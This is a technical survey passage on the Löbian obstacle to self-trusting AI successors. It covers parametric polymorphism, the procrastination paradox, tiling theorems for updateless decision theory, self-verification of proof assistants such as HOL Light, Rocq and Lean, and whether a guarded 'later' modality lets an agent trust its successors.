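Consistency is enough for some goals. A Π₁ sentence states that no number passes a certain check. If Tₙ₊₁ proved a false Π₁ sentence, some number would pass the check. Tₙ₊₁ could verify this and prove the sentence's negation too, so it would be inconsistent. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it also proves that every Π₁ theorem of Tₙ₊₁ is true. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", provided a computation can check whether the world still exists at a given time.

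The later theories still prove slightly less, since Tₙ₊₁ can't prove its own consistency. But from some point on, they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, the usual measure of a theory's strength. An agent can therefore have arbitrarily many generations of successors without losing strength in this sense.

### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other main construction uses a single system for every generation. They call it parametric polymorphism. The system, T_κ, extends Peano arithmetic with a constant κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number. For every formula φ(x), which may mention κ, it has the axiom

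κ > 0 → for every n, □φ(n) → φ(n)[κ−1/κ].

Here □ means provability in T_κ itself, and [κ−1/κ] means that κ−1 replaces κ throughout the formula. So if T_κ proves a statement about κ, and κ is positive, the statement is true of κ−1.

T_κ is consistent, because its axioms are true of the ordinary natural numbers whatever the value of κ. The proof is by induction on that value:

- **κ = 0:** The condition κ > 0 is false, so the axiom is true.
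- **κ = n + 1:** By the induction hypothesis, all the axioms of T_κ are true when κ = n. If □φ is true, then φ has a proof from those axioms, so φ is also true when κ = n. But this is what φ[κ−1/κ] states when κ = n + 1.

Every theorem of T_κ is therefore true for every value of κ, and any theorem that doesn't mention κ is simply true.

If P doesn't mention κ, the axiom gives κ > 0 → (□P → P). So T_κ proves that if κ is positive, then T_κ is sound for such statements. Löb's theorem still applies, so T_κ can't prove that κ is positive.

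To use T_κ, an agent needs a goal that mentions κ. Suppose that at time t it performs an action only after proving that the action keeps the world safe for κ steps, starting at t. The parent can then approve a successor that will act at time t + 1 by the same rule:

1. If the successor performs b, it has proved that b keeps the world safe for κ steps from t + 1.
2. If κ > 0, the axiom implies that b keeps the world safe for κ − 1 steps from t + 1.
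3. Building the successor does no harm at time t, so the world is safe for κ steps from t.
4. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove.

The parent has now proved what its own rule requires, and the successor can approve another agent in the same way. Since theorems of T_κ hold for every value of κ, the world is safe for any number of steps. κ works much like a step index.

It is less clear what an agent would mean by κ. One complaint is that the agent must expect its chain of trustworthy successors to end after κ generations. The post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* tries to avoid this by using ordinals instead of numbers. In the discussion of the post, one participant replied that the agent never discovers anything about κ and can always build another successor. The two points are compatible because T_κ never rules out a larger κ, but also never proves that κ is large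 enough for any particular generation.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent that trusts its successors too easily may leave all the work to them. The procrastination paradox involves an endless series of agents, one for each time step. At least one of them must press a button, but it doesn't matter when. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will.

Suppose each agent can prove that the next agent's proofs are sound. The agent at step n can reason as follows:

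1. The agent at step n + 1 will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will.
2. If it has such a proof, a later agent will press the button, because its proofs are **sound**.
3. In both cases, some agent after step n will press the button.
4. So the agent at step n can leave it alone.

Every agent reasons this way, and nobody ever presses the button.

An ordinary proof-based agent doesn't have this problem, because Löb's theorem blocks step 2. The agent can't prove that a later agent will press the button, so it presses the button itself. The chain of ever weaker systems is also safe, because its last agent has no later agent to rely on.

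The paradox does affect endless chains in which each theory proves the next one sound. Every agent in such a chain proves that a later agent will press the button, and every one is wrong. The argument doesn't depend on ψ. If a program can list the axioms of all the theories, the theories in such a chain can't all be sound. Fallenstein's chain avoids the paradox because "a later agent will press the button" is not a Π₁ sentence. Agents that use T_κ also can't all leave the button unpressed, because the false conclusion that a later agent will press it would be a theorem that doesn't mention κ.

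Step 3 is a recursion without a base case. In a finite universe, or with a deadline, somebody does press the button, but a deadline brings back a counter that runs down with each generation. Real successors sometimes fail, so an agent that weighs probabilities would rather press the button now if the chance of failure matters enough to it. Probabilities alone don't guarantee this, and a probabilistic logic that Christiano and colleagues proposed for self-referential reasoning is still open to the paradox.

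### Is the obstacle real?

One proposal for escaping the obstacle starts from the fact that any agent using a logic L must already believe that L is sound, or it would have no reason to act on proofs in L. This belief is about how the formulas of L relate to the world, so it is not a formula of L, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. The agent can then accept any proof in L, whoever finds it.

Critics reply that the proposal doesn't describe a different agent. If the agent doesn't use the belief in its reasoning, the derivation still stops at line 2. If it does, the agent is using a stronger system, L plus "L is sound". It can then trust a successor that uses L, but not one that shares its belief that L is sound. The proposer answers that the successor doesn't need this belief, because it only has to produce valid proofs in L. This works for one generation, but a successor that acts only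 on proofs in L can't approve a further agent of the same kind, so the descending chain remains.

Other sceptics accept the theorem but doubt that it matters in practice. Programmers routinely prove facts about particular programs, even though no algorithm can decide such facts for all programs. Perhaps an AI system could similarly keep a fixed proof checker and rewrite everything else, as long as each change came with a proof of its safety. Defenders of the research reply that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff started with this design. The fixed checker will never receive a proof for a change that lets the new program act on its own unseen proofs. The sceptics' design therefore works only if every important decision still goes through the original checker, which may be acceptable for a system whose foundations never need to change.

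Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that the obstacle does not depend on unlimited computing power, but none of this shows that an actual AI system would reason by formal proof. In the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a defender of the work granted that its value for building safe AI was "neither obvious nor certain", but argued that a precisely stated difficulty is a good place to start.

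### Logics that avoid Löb's theorem

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) points out that the same problem affects standard logics of knowledge and belief. These logics usually include necessitation, distributivity and positive introspection (BP → BBP, where BP means "the agent believes P"), which corresponds to internal necessitation. If the agent can also consider sentences such as "if I believe this sentence, then P", Löb's theorem follows for B. Most of these logics also assume that the agent never believes a contradiction (B⊥ → ⊥). Together with Löb's theorem, this assumption makes the logic inconsistent, for the same reason that a consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency.

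Ahrenbach replaces positive introspection with the requirement that if an agent believes P, it considers it possible that it knows P. A second, weaker logic requires only that the agent's knowledge doesn't rule out that it knows P. He calls both logics Löb-safe.

They are not safe for knowledge, though. Both logics keep necessitation for knowledge and the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. Let S be the sentence "the agent doesn't know S". If the agent knows S, then S is true, so the agent doesn't know S. This proves that the agent doesn't know S, which is S itself. By necessitation, the agent then knows S, a contradiction. This argument, known as the paradox of the knower, goes back to David Kaplan and Richard Montague and doesn't use positive introspection. Ahrenbach's logics avoid it only if their language can't express S, and he rejects that solution for the standard logics.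 The argument doesn't apply to his belief operator on its own, since beliefs can be false.

Even for belief, dropping positive introspection doesn't help the agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model. Their proofs are checkable, so internal necessitation follows, and a designer can't simply leave it out.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

Most models of rational choice use probabilities instead of proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. One reason is that distributivity can fail, meaning an agent can believe A and "A implies B" without believing B. Suppose we count a statement as believed if its probability is at least 99%. If A and "A implies B" each have probability 99%, B may have a probability of only 98%.

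Even without an obstacle, some such agents don't tile. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An agent that considers only its present situation refuses to pay after heads, so before the toss it would want to modify itself into an agent that pays.

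Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this conflict. The agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. Demski and colleagues prove tiling theorems for two versions. The later version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy at once, with an action for every possible observation. The proofs assume that rewards depend only on what an agent does, not on how it decides. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good alternative that behaves the same without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues consider this result unsatisfying because a single computation has fixed every later action, so the agent has no successor to trust.

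The earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses each action separately, so it has to reason about choices it hasn't made yet. It can also fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, without remembering its first choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red, although choosing green both times would earn $10. Such an agent could benefit from modifying itself, so the theorem must assume no such problem arises.

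In the main theorem, a self-modification can force only one later action. The proof compares it with the best action that modifies nothing:

1. **Fairness:** Modifying itself is worth as much to the agent as only pretending to, if it would take the forced action later anyway.
2. This is worth at most as much as the best available pair of actions, one now and one later.
3. **Faith in joint argmax:** Suppose the agent knows only that its later action will be the one from the best pair, but not which action that is. It still expects at least the value of the best pair.
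4. **Action coordination:** The later action from the best pair is also the one that looks best by itself.
5. **Knowledge of the decision procedure:** The agent already knows that it will choose the later action that looks best by itself, so the supposition in step 3 adds nothing.

So no self-modification is worth more than the best action that modifies nothing.

Like the soundness schema in the proof-based model, step 3 lets the agent go from "my later self will choose by this procedure" to "the choice will be good". Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this step, but Demski and colleagues assume it rather than derive it. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit that this almost violates the Vingean principle. Their theorem also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, which are difficult to define without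 contradiction. It shows that the agent has no reason to change itself, but not that the agent would approve a more capable successor.

Demski and colleagues expect a more realistic theorem to use logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. This is difficult because an agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) does what it would have committed to at the start, when a logical inductor's probabilities are almost arbitrary.

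A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption in step 3 to allow an error of up to ε. The later steps don't magnify the error, so a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. For an agent that learns over many rounds, the paper proves that the average error tends to zero, given further conditions on how the agent learns and how its choices depend on each other.

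An agent with a long-run average error of zero can still make mistakes in individual rounds, and a single mistaken self-modification could be permanent. Demski and colleagues point out that learning is of limited help here, because an agent never finishes observing the consequences of a permanent change to itself. They therefore expect even the most realistic tiling theorems to cover only some self-modifications.

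## What do proof assistants do when they must vouch for themselves?

A proof assistant can prove that its own checking program applies the rules of its logic correctly. But if those rules are consistent, it can't prove their consistency without an extra assumption. The developers of HOL Light, Rocq and Lean have each had to decide what to prove about their own system and what to assume.

### Two claims about a kernel

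The kernel of a proof assistant is the part that accepts or rejects finished proofs. Users can add complicated tools that search for proofs, and a mistake in such a tool does no harm as long as the kernel checks the result. But a mistake in the kernel could let through a proof of anything.

Let S be the logic of the proof assistant. To certify its own kernel, the assistant would have to prove in S that whatever the kernel accepts is true. This combines two claims:

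- **Implementation correctness:** If the kernel accepts a proof of P, then P follows from the rules of S.
- **Soundness:** If P follows from the rules of S, then P is true. This is the soundness schema, which includes the consistency of S.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem blocks only a proof of the soundness claim. Implementation correctness means that a program follows a given list of rules. A program can follow inconsistent rules perfectly, so proving that the kernel is correct doesn't prove that S is consistent.

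Both kinds of error have occurred in HOL, a family of proof assistants for higher-order logic, and *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (Harrison, 2006) gives examples. Early versions had a faulty rule for definitions. It allowed a constant's definition to depend on a type that the constant's type didn't mention, so one constant could have a different value for each choice of that type. Other versions had correct rules, but their code sometimes confused two variables with the same name.

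### HOL Light

HOL Light is a member of this family with a kernel of about 400 lines. Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of this kernel. Since HOL can't prove its own consistency, he proved two nearby results:

- HOL with an added axiom, I, proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

Both proofs interpret every type as a set and every formula as true or false, then show that each rule derives only true formulas from true formulas. They differ in how many sets they need. Without the axiom of infinity, we can interpret the basic type of individuals as a set with one element. Every type built from it is then finite, and a single infinite set, which HOL proves exists, can contain all of them.

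The axiom of infinity requires the individuals to form an infinite set, such as ℕ. The interpretation must also cover the set of all subsets of ℕ, the set of all subsets of that set, and so on. HOL can't prove that any one set is large enough to hold this whole sequence, so the axiom I asserts that one exists. Ordinary set theory proves that such a set exists, which makes I a mild assumption for most mathematicians.

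The result without infinity is useful because it covers the errors that worried Harrison. Almost all known implementation bugs in HOL systems involved renaming variables, and they led to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. For example, suppose the first x in the function λx.x has type bool and the second has type α. HOL treats these as different variables, so the function ignores its input. Replacing α with bool would make the two variables the same and turn the function into the identity, so the kernel has to rename one of them first. Harrison proved that his model of the kernel's renaming code does this correctly.

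A bug in HOL Light could in principle have made it accept a false proof of its own correctness. Harrison considers it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would appear in exactly this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but a very different implementation.

His model left out the rules for definitions and some features of OCaml, the programming language in which the kernel is written. OCaml's strings were mutable, so a program could edit the text inside a theorem after the kernel had approved it. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (2016), Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added the rules for definitions. They also produced a kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a mathematically exact definition, and proved that the kernel follows the logic's rules. According to *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014), the move to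 CakeML fixed the problem with mutable strings.

The newest system in this line is Candle, a clone of HOL Light that runs on CakeML. Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025) prove in *Candle* that every theorem the system exports is valid in higher-order logic. Their proof covers the whole system down to its machine code. They checked the proof in HOL4, another member of the HOL family, so anyone relying on it still has to trust HOL4 and the hardware.

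### From "provable" to "true" in HOL4

These proofs show that HOL's theorems are true in some interpretation. An agent that relies on another system's proof of φ needs more, because it has to conclude φ itself. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes a tool built in HOL4 that proves this step, "if φ is provable, then φ", for almost any φ the user supplies.

The tool uses HOL at both levels: outer HOL is the meta level, in which HOL4 reasons, and inner HOL is the object level. Write ⌜φ⌝ for the formula of inner HOL that corresponds to φ. The argument has three steps:

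1. Suppose inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝.
2. By the soundness theorem from the earlier work on HOL, ⌜φ⌝ is true in every model of inner HOL.
3. In one particular model, ⌜φ⌝ is true exactly when φ holds in outer HOL. So φ holds.

The new work was in step 3, where the model must give every symbol in ⌜φ⌝ the meaning it has in outer HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar assume a very large type μ, whose elements serve as sets, and copy the other types of outer HOL into it. For example, if x is a number, the tool proves that the inner term ⌜x + 1⌝ denotes the copy of x + 1. It proves such a theorem for each part of a formula, starting with the smallest, and combines these theorems into one for the whole formula. It also repeats users' definitions of constants and types inside the model.

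The tool can't copy μ into itself, so φ must not mention μ. The tool works even if φ is false, in which case the theorem implies that inner HOL doesn't prove ⌜φ⌝.

Fallenstein and Kumar assume that μ has the size of a strongly inaccessible cardinal. Such a size is uncountable, and taking all subsets of a smaller set, or the union of fewer than μ smaller sets, always gives another smaller set. This assumption is stronger than the tool needs, but it is easier to judge than one made up for the purpose because set theorists have studied inaccessible cardinals thoroughly.

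The assumption, written A here, also explains why Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Outer HOL proves A → (□φ → φ), where □φ means that φ is provable in inner HOL, whose proofs may not use A. Taking φ to be ⊥ shows that A implies the consistency of HOL. So if HOL is consistent, it can't prove A, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Systems that replace themselves

Fallenstein and Kumar's motivating example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install a new version of itself. One safe design accepts an update only if it leaves the update mechanism, including the proof checker, unchanged and comes with a proof that the new version is safe until the next update. Because the checker never changes, the developers need to make the step from "provable" to "true" only once when they verify this design.

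Updates that also change the update mechanism are harder to allow. The new version may then accept further versions by its own rules, so the first version needs a proof that those rules are safe. The tool described so far can't establish this, because its assumption A is available only outside the inner proofs. If the inner proofs may assume one inaccessible cardinal, the outer theorem needs two, and in general n inside require n + 1 outside, so successive versions again form a descending chain, each weaker than the one before.

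The remedy is to let the number vary. Let LCA(t) mean, roughly, that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. Let Safe(t, v) mean that the system v, together with any versions that replace it, stays safe for t updates. A system accepts a new version w only with a proof in HOL of

for every t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, w).

Call this statement the certificate for w. Fallenstein and Kumar's tool proves that if HOL proves the certificate, then

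for every t, LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, w).

The developers of v can now prove the certificate for v itself:

1. For t = 0, they verify v's own behaviour in the usual way, without considering updates.
2. For t + 1, they assume LCA(t + 1) and suppose that v replaces itself with w. Then v has checked a proof of the certificate for w.
3. By the tool's theorem, Safe(t, w) holds.
4. Since v is safe until the update and w stays safe for t more, Safe(t + 1, v) holds.

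Each update uses up one inaccessible cardinal but also reduces the number of remaining updates by one. The two changes cancel, so w can use the same argument to approve its own successor. Parametric polymorphism relies on the same cancellation when it replaces κ with κ − 1. Fallenstein and Kumar call their version model polymorphism, because the proof builds a slightly different model of HOL for each t.

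Someone outside the system still has to accept LCA(t) for every t. Under this assumption, the first system is safe for any number of updates. The assumption is true in some models of HOL if there is a Mahlo cardinal, an inaccessible cardinal κ with κ inaccessible cardinals up to it. Assuming a Mahlo cardinal exists is much stronger than assuming a single inaccessible cardinal does, though set theorists make the stronger assumption fairly often.

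Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the logic but left a system that updates itself for future work. An existing proof assistant, Milawa, lets users replace its entire proof checker if they first prove that everything the new checker accepts was already provable with the old one. This avoids the obstacle because the proof only compares what is provable with each checker and doesn't require showing that provable statements are true. The new checker can be faster or more convenient, but it can't prove anything the old one couldn't.

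### Rocq

The MetaCoq project, now called MetaRocq, verifies a type checker for Rocq in Rocq. According to *Touring the MetaCoq Project (Invited Paper)* (Sozeau, 2021), the project precisely defines Rocq's type theory and proves that programs keep their types when they run. It also provides a checker that is correct and complete for this theory, meaning that it accepts exactly the programs that the rules allow.

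The MetaCoq checker has to run programs to compare types, so it is guaranteed to give an answer only if every such run finishes. *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023) points out that the checker therefore assumes this property, called normalisation.

Normalisation implies consistency. If some program had the empty type, its normal form would be a value of that type, which is impossible. So by Gödel's theorem, Rocq can't prove normalisation for its own full theory unless it is inconsistent. This limit applies here even though the aim was only to show that a program follows the rules, because the proof must also show that the program always finishes.

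As of 2024, the project also took the guard checker as given. This part of Rocq decides which recursive definitions are certain to terminate, and it has caused soundness bugs. Even so, the verification revealed that Rocq's official type checker sometimes rejected valid programs, and the developers fixed this in version 8.14.

### Lean

In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) presents a second kernel for Lean, written in Lean itself so that he can prove theorems about it. In his test, it checked all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the official C++ kernel.

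Carneiro couldn't assume normalisation as MetaCoq does, because it is false for Lean. A construction by Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand gives well-typed Lean programs whose evaluation never ends. Carneiro's kernel limits how deeply certain functions may call each other and reports an error at the limit. A depth of 1,000 was enough for all of Mathlib. With this limit, he can state correctness without assuming that evaluation finishes, as the claim that any proof the kernel accepts follows the rules. The kernel may fail to accept some valid proofs, but that doesn't threaten soundness.

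In 2019 Carneiro gave a proof that Lean's rules are consistent, assuming ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. Lean 4 has since changed the rules enough that this proof no longer applies directly. While formalising his earlier work, he also found an error in it that affects a theorem that each program has essentially only one type. He needs this theorem to prove the kernel correct, but the consistency proof can avoid it.

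In the 2026 version, Carneiro reports that parts of the kernel now have a correctness proof and that the work uncovered one soundness bug, since fixed. According to the announcement of a January 2026 POPL talk, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, he had verified large parts of the type checker, but some problems about Lean's theory were still open.

### The trust that remains

Most users of proof assistants don't wait for these projects to finish. In slides for his 2006 paper, Harrison describes a "robust view" that bugs in provers do happen but are unlikely to produce an apparent proof of a result anyone cares about. On this view, even the least reliable prover is far more reliable than most hand proofs, and a mistake in stating the theorem is more likely than a mistake in checking it.

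The robust view is about accidents, so it is less reassuring if someone is looking for a bug. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar, who co-wrote the 2015 paper with Fallenstein, discovered that Lean's kernel could be made to accept a proof of ⊥. According to the release notes in *The Lean Language Reference* (2026), the kernel skipped a check for certain complicated data types. The error was in the program, not in Lean's rules. Lean4Lean had the same bug because Carneiro had translated this part from the official kernel.

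A popular independent checker, nanoda, did perform the missing check, but it had a different bug, which its developers had fixed only about a week before the report. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs, so it could pass the official kernel and an outdated nanoda. *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* indicates that Kumar had used an AI model and couldn't rule out that it had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that the two discoveries came so close together because AI models had become strong enough to find such bugs.

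The Lean developers responded by promising more testing and more independent checkers. In January, Breitner (2026) had already announced the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs many checkers on the same collection of valid and invalid proofs. In late November it listed 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program, in languages from Rust to COBOL. The official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs, but nine entries accepted at least one. The fastest entry checked Mathlib in about one minute of processor time, compared with 34 minutes for the official kernel.

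Independent checkers test only whether the rules are implemented correctly. They all apply the same rules, so if the rules allowed a proof of ⊥, every correct checker would accept it. Users therefore also rely on proofs like Harrison's and Carneiro's, which show that the rules are consistent if set theory with some additional axioms is consistent. Mathematicians have used and studied those axioms for decades without finding a contradiction.

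## Would a "later" modality let an agent trust its successors?

The later modality lets an agent prove that an endless chain of successors is safe, as long as the agent can verify from their code that each action is harmless. It doesn't help an agent that knows only what its successors accept as proof, because no rule for ▷ leads from □P to P. Adding the axiom □P → ▷P partly solves this problem but has a drawback.

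*Introspective Theories and Geminal Categories* treats Löb's theorem and guarded recursion as one formal pattern, but that doesn't settle what an agent may conclude about another agent. The argument below addresses that question from the definitions of the two modalities and is not a published theorem.

### An endless chain of safe machines

Consider a program that controls a robot arm. At each time step it reads the sensors, sends one command to the motors, and installs the program that will control the arm at the next step. A command is harmless if its force stays within a fixed limit. We can define safety by guarded recursion:

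Safe(p) = "whatever the sensors show, p's command is harmless, and ▷Safe(q) holds for the program q that p installs".

Let c be a program that computes a command in some complicated way, reduces the force to the limit if it is too high, sends the command, and installs an exact copy of itself. Löb induction proves Safe(c):

1. Assume ▷Safe(c).
2. Just before sending a command, c caps its force. So the command is harmless.
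3. The program that c installs is c. The second half of the definition therefore requires ▷Safe(c), which is the assumption.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give Safe(c). This proves ▷Safe(c) → Safe(c), so Safe(c) follows by the strong Löb rule.

In the step-indexed model, Safe(c) holds at index n exactly when the first n + 1 commands are harmless. Since Safe(c) holds at every index, every command in the endless run is harmless.

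The successors don't have to be identical. If every program in some set C caps its commands and installs only programs in C, the same proof shows that Safe(p) holds for every p in C. The programs in C may compute their commands in different ways, and later ones may be much better at it.

This looks like what the Löbian obstacle rules out. The chain has no end, no machine is weaker than the one before, and one short proof covers every machine. People who verify recursive functions in Iris routinely write such proofs. A sceptic could conclude that the obstacle comes from a poor choice of modality, and that agents should reason with ▷ instead of □.

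### What the proof takes from the code

Step 2 uses the way c produces commands to prove that the current command is harmless. The Löb hypothesis, ▷Safe(c), does not help with this step because it is only about later commands.

Suppose a proof search replaces the cap. Let H(b) mean that command b is harmless, and let d be a program that sends b only after finding a proof of H(b) in a system S. Like c, d installs a copy of itself. Step 3 goes through as before, but step 2 needs H(b), and we can infer only □H(b) from d's code. To get H(b), we also need □H(b) → H(b), an instance of the soundness schema. If we are reasoning in S, Löb's theorem implies that we can prove this instance only if we can already prove H(b). The strong Löb rule doesn't help, because it requires a proof that H(b) follows from ▷H(b), and nothing in d's code provides one.

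We can read the code of both c and d, but c's code restricts the commands, while d's code restricts only the evidence that d accepts for them. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study agents for which this difference is explicit. Each agent has a default policy, such as doing nothing, and a suggester, a clever component that its designers don't fully trust. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof that the action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof, and takes the default action if the proof is invalid or missing.

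A parent of this kind can read its successor's code and prove that the successor will always take either the default action or an action backed by a valid proof. But the parent can't conclude from this that the successor will do at least as well as its default policy, because the parent again can't infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is provable.

The parent chooses what to build, so it could insist on successors like c, whose behaviour it can check from the code. This is a good answer when harm has a simple description, such as too much force, but a weaker one when nobody can say in advance which actions are harmful, as with a machine that designs new hardware or writes its own successors. Such a machine has to work out for itself whether an action is safe, so the parent's confidence must depend on how the machine reasons.

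### An axiom that connects the two modalities

Although ▷ can't replace the soundness schema, it can weaken it to something that an agent may safely believe about its own system. Suppose that S has the axiom

□P → ▷P

for every P, where □ means provability in S itself. According to this axiom, whatever S proves is true one step later. Let Safeₜ mean "no harm occurs at time t, and ▷Safeₜ₊₁". At time t, a machine performs an action b only after proving b → Safeₜ in S. (If it finds no proof, it switches itself off, and we assume that everyone can prove this harmless.) A parent can now approve a successor that follows the same rule:

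1. Building the successor does no harm at time t.
2. If the successor performs b at time t + 1, it has proved b → Safeₜ₊₁. So □(b → Safeₜ₊₁).
3. By the axiom, ▷(b → Safeₜ₊₁).
4. Since b takes place, ▷b holds by the completeness principle. With step 3 and distributivity, this gives ▷Safeₜ₊₁.
5. Steps 1 and 4 give Safeₜ.

The parent has proved what its own rule requires without seeing any of the successor's proofs. The axiom supplies only ▷Safeₜ₊₁, but the definition of Safeₜ requires nothing stronger.

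This is parametric polymorphism in another notation. A statement φ about the constant κ counts as true at index n if it is true when κ = n. The statement "if κ > 0, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ" then has the same truth conditions as ▷φ, because it is true at index 0, and it is true at index n + 1 exactly when φ is true at n. So the special axiom of T_κ amounts to □φ → ▷φ, at least for statements like "the world is safe for κ steps", which stay true when κ gets smaller.

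In a system S with this axiom, Löb's theorem yields a form of the guarded rule. If S proves ▷P → P, then by the axiom it proves □P → P, and so by Löb's theorem it proves P.

The price concerns the removal of ▷. Many guarded logics have the rule that if ▷P is a theorem, so is P, but S can't have both this rule and the new axiom. Suppose it did. Then S would prove each of the following:

1. □▷⊥ → □⊥, because adding one use of the rule to a proof of ▷⊥ gives a proof of ⊥.
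2. □⊥ → ▷⊥, by the axiom.
3. □▷⊥ → ▷⊥, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ▷⊥, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.
5. ⊥, from line 4 by the rule.

The axiom and the rule conflict because they depend on the step index in opposite directions. We justify the axiom by induction on the index. If all theorems of S hold at n, then a provable P holds at n, so ▷P holds at n + 1. But the rule infers that P holds at n from ▷P holding at n + 1, which the induction hasn't reached. Someone outside S may still apply the rule to S's theorems, but an agent inside S may not.

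Clocks lead to the same conflict. Suppose S proves □P → ▷P for an arbitrary clock and a statement P that mentions no clock. Then □P implies ▷P on every clock. The operation *force* removes the ▷, which gives □P → P, the full soundness schema. To avoid this, an agent would have to treat the axiom as an assumption about one particular clock. The side condition on clocks then prevents it from using *force* on anything derived from that assumption.

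### Who removes the ▷

We need an adequacy theorem to learn something about a real program from a guarded proof, and proving that theorem takes a stronger system. For example, in a guarded logic we can derive from Safe(c) that the hundredth command is harmless, but with 99 copies of ▷ in front of the statement. In Iris, the argument that removes them takes place in Rocq.

An agent could try the same arrangement, with a guarded logic for reasoning about its successor and an outer system for removing the ▷s. But the agent and any successor of the same kind would then act on the outer system's conclusions, so the parent would again have to trust outer-system proofs it hasn't seen. The parent could trust a successor that used only the guarded logic, but that successor would be weaker than the parent, and the descending chain would return. People who use Iris avoid the regress because they accept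 Rocq's theorems without requiring a proof in Rocq that Rocq is sound.

Without an outer system, an agent may not even be able to judge staying as it is. Fallenstein and Soares show this for the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that rewriting is better than carrying on. If the machine carries on, it will still rely on the same theory, which it can't prove consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a machine using one could accept any plan, including, by luck, the best possible one. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

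The outer system also explains why κ appears in an agent's goal while step indices don't appear in the final theorem of an Iris proof. Both numbers fall by one at each step. In Iris, the adequacy theorem covers every index at once, so the final theorem describes the whole run. The designer of the first T_κ agent can do the same from outside, but the agent itself can't even prove that κ is positive. According to a participant in the discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, such agents think they might be inconsistent after step κ but don't mind because they don't care about the world after that step.

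### A promise that no machine keeps

So far, the goal has been to avoid harm. Suppose instead that some machine in the chain has to press a button, and that it doesn't matter when. The obvious definition resembles the one for safety, with "or" in place of "and":

Eventually(p) = "p presses the button now, or ▷Eventually(q) holds for the program q that p installs".

Let idle be a program that never presses the button and installs a copy of itself. Löb induction proves Eventually(idle):

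1. Assume ▷Eventually(idle).
2. The program that idle installs is idle, so the second half of the definition holds.
3. This gives Eventually(idle), so ▷Eventually(idle) → Eventually(idle).
4. By the strong Löb rule, Eventually(idle).

The proof is valid and the logic is still consistent, but Eventually(p) doesn't guarantee that p ever presses the button. At index 0, ▷Eventually(q) is true for any program q, so Eventually(p) is true for every p. If it is true for every program at index n, it is also true for every program at n + 1. Eventually(p) therefore holds for all programs at all indices and carries no information for an adequacy theorem to extract. If we unfold the definition a hundred times, we learn that either the button gets pressed within a hundred steps or something holds under a hundred copies of ▷, and for idle only the second is true.

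Safe and Eventually both rely on every ▷P being true at index 0. This is harmless for Safe, because at index 0 the statement covers only the first command, and higher indices cover the rest. But the truth of ▷P at index 0 is the only evidence for Eventually.

Without the ▷, the equation for Eventually has more than one solution, including "some machine in the chain presses the button" and "true for every program". Temporal logic, the logic of "always" and "eventually", defines "eventually" as the strongest solution, which is the first of these. Guarded recursion allows only one solution, which here is the weakest, "true for every program". The weakest solution is the right one for "always", so guarded recursion handles Safe correctly.

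*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* contains nearly the same equation in a setting with probabilities. A reflective oracle answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. In the paper, A(i) means that agent i presses the button, and B(i) means "A(i) or B(i + 1)". Agent i must press the button if the oracle gives B(i + 1) a probability below 1, and otherwise it may do anything.

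The oracle has to assign every B(i) probability 1. If it assigned some B(i) a lower probability, then B(i + 1), which implies B(i), would also have a probability below 1. Agent i would then have to press the button, which would make B(i) certain and contradict the assumption. But once every B(i) has probability 1, no agent is required to press, so the oracle can consistently assign probability 1 to the button being pressed even though no agent ever presses it.

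Agents that reason with ▷ can fail in the same way. Suppose each machine presses the button unless it can prove ▷Eventually for the program it would install. The proof about idle works for a machine that leaves the button alone and copies itself, so every machine leaves the button alone. The Löbian obstacle protects an ordinary proof-based agent from this, and Fallenstein and Soares describe it as how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. An agent that reasons with ▷ loses that protection for goals of this kind.

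### Goals that finite evidence can refute

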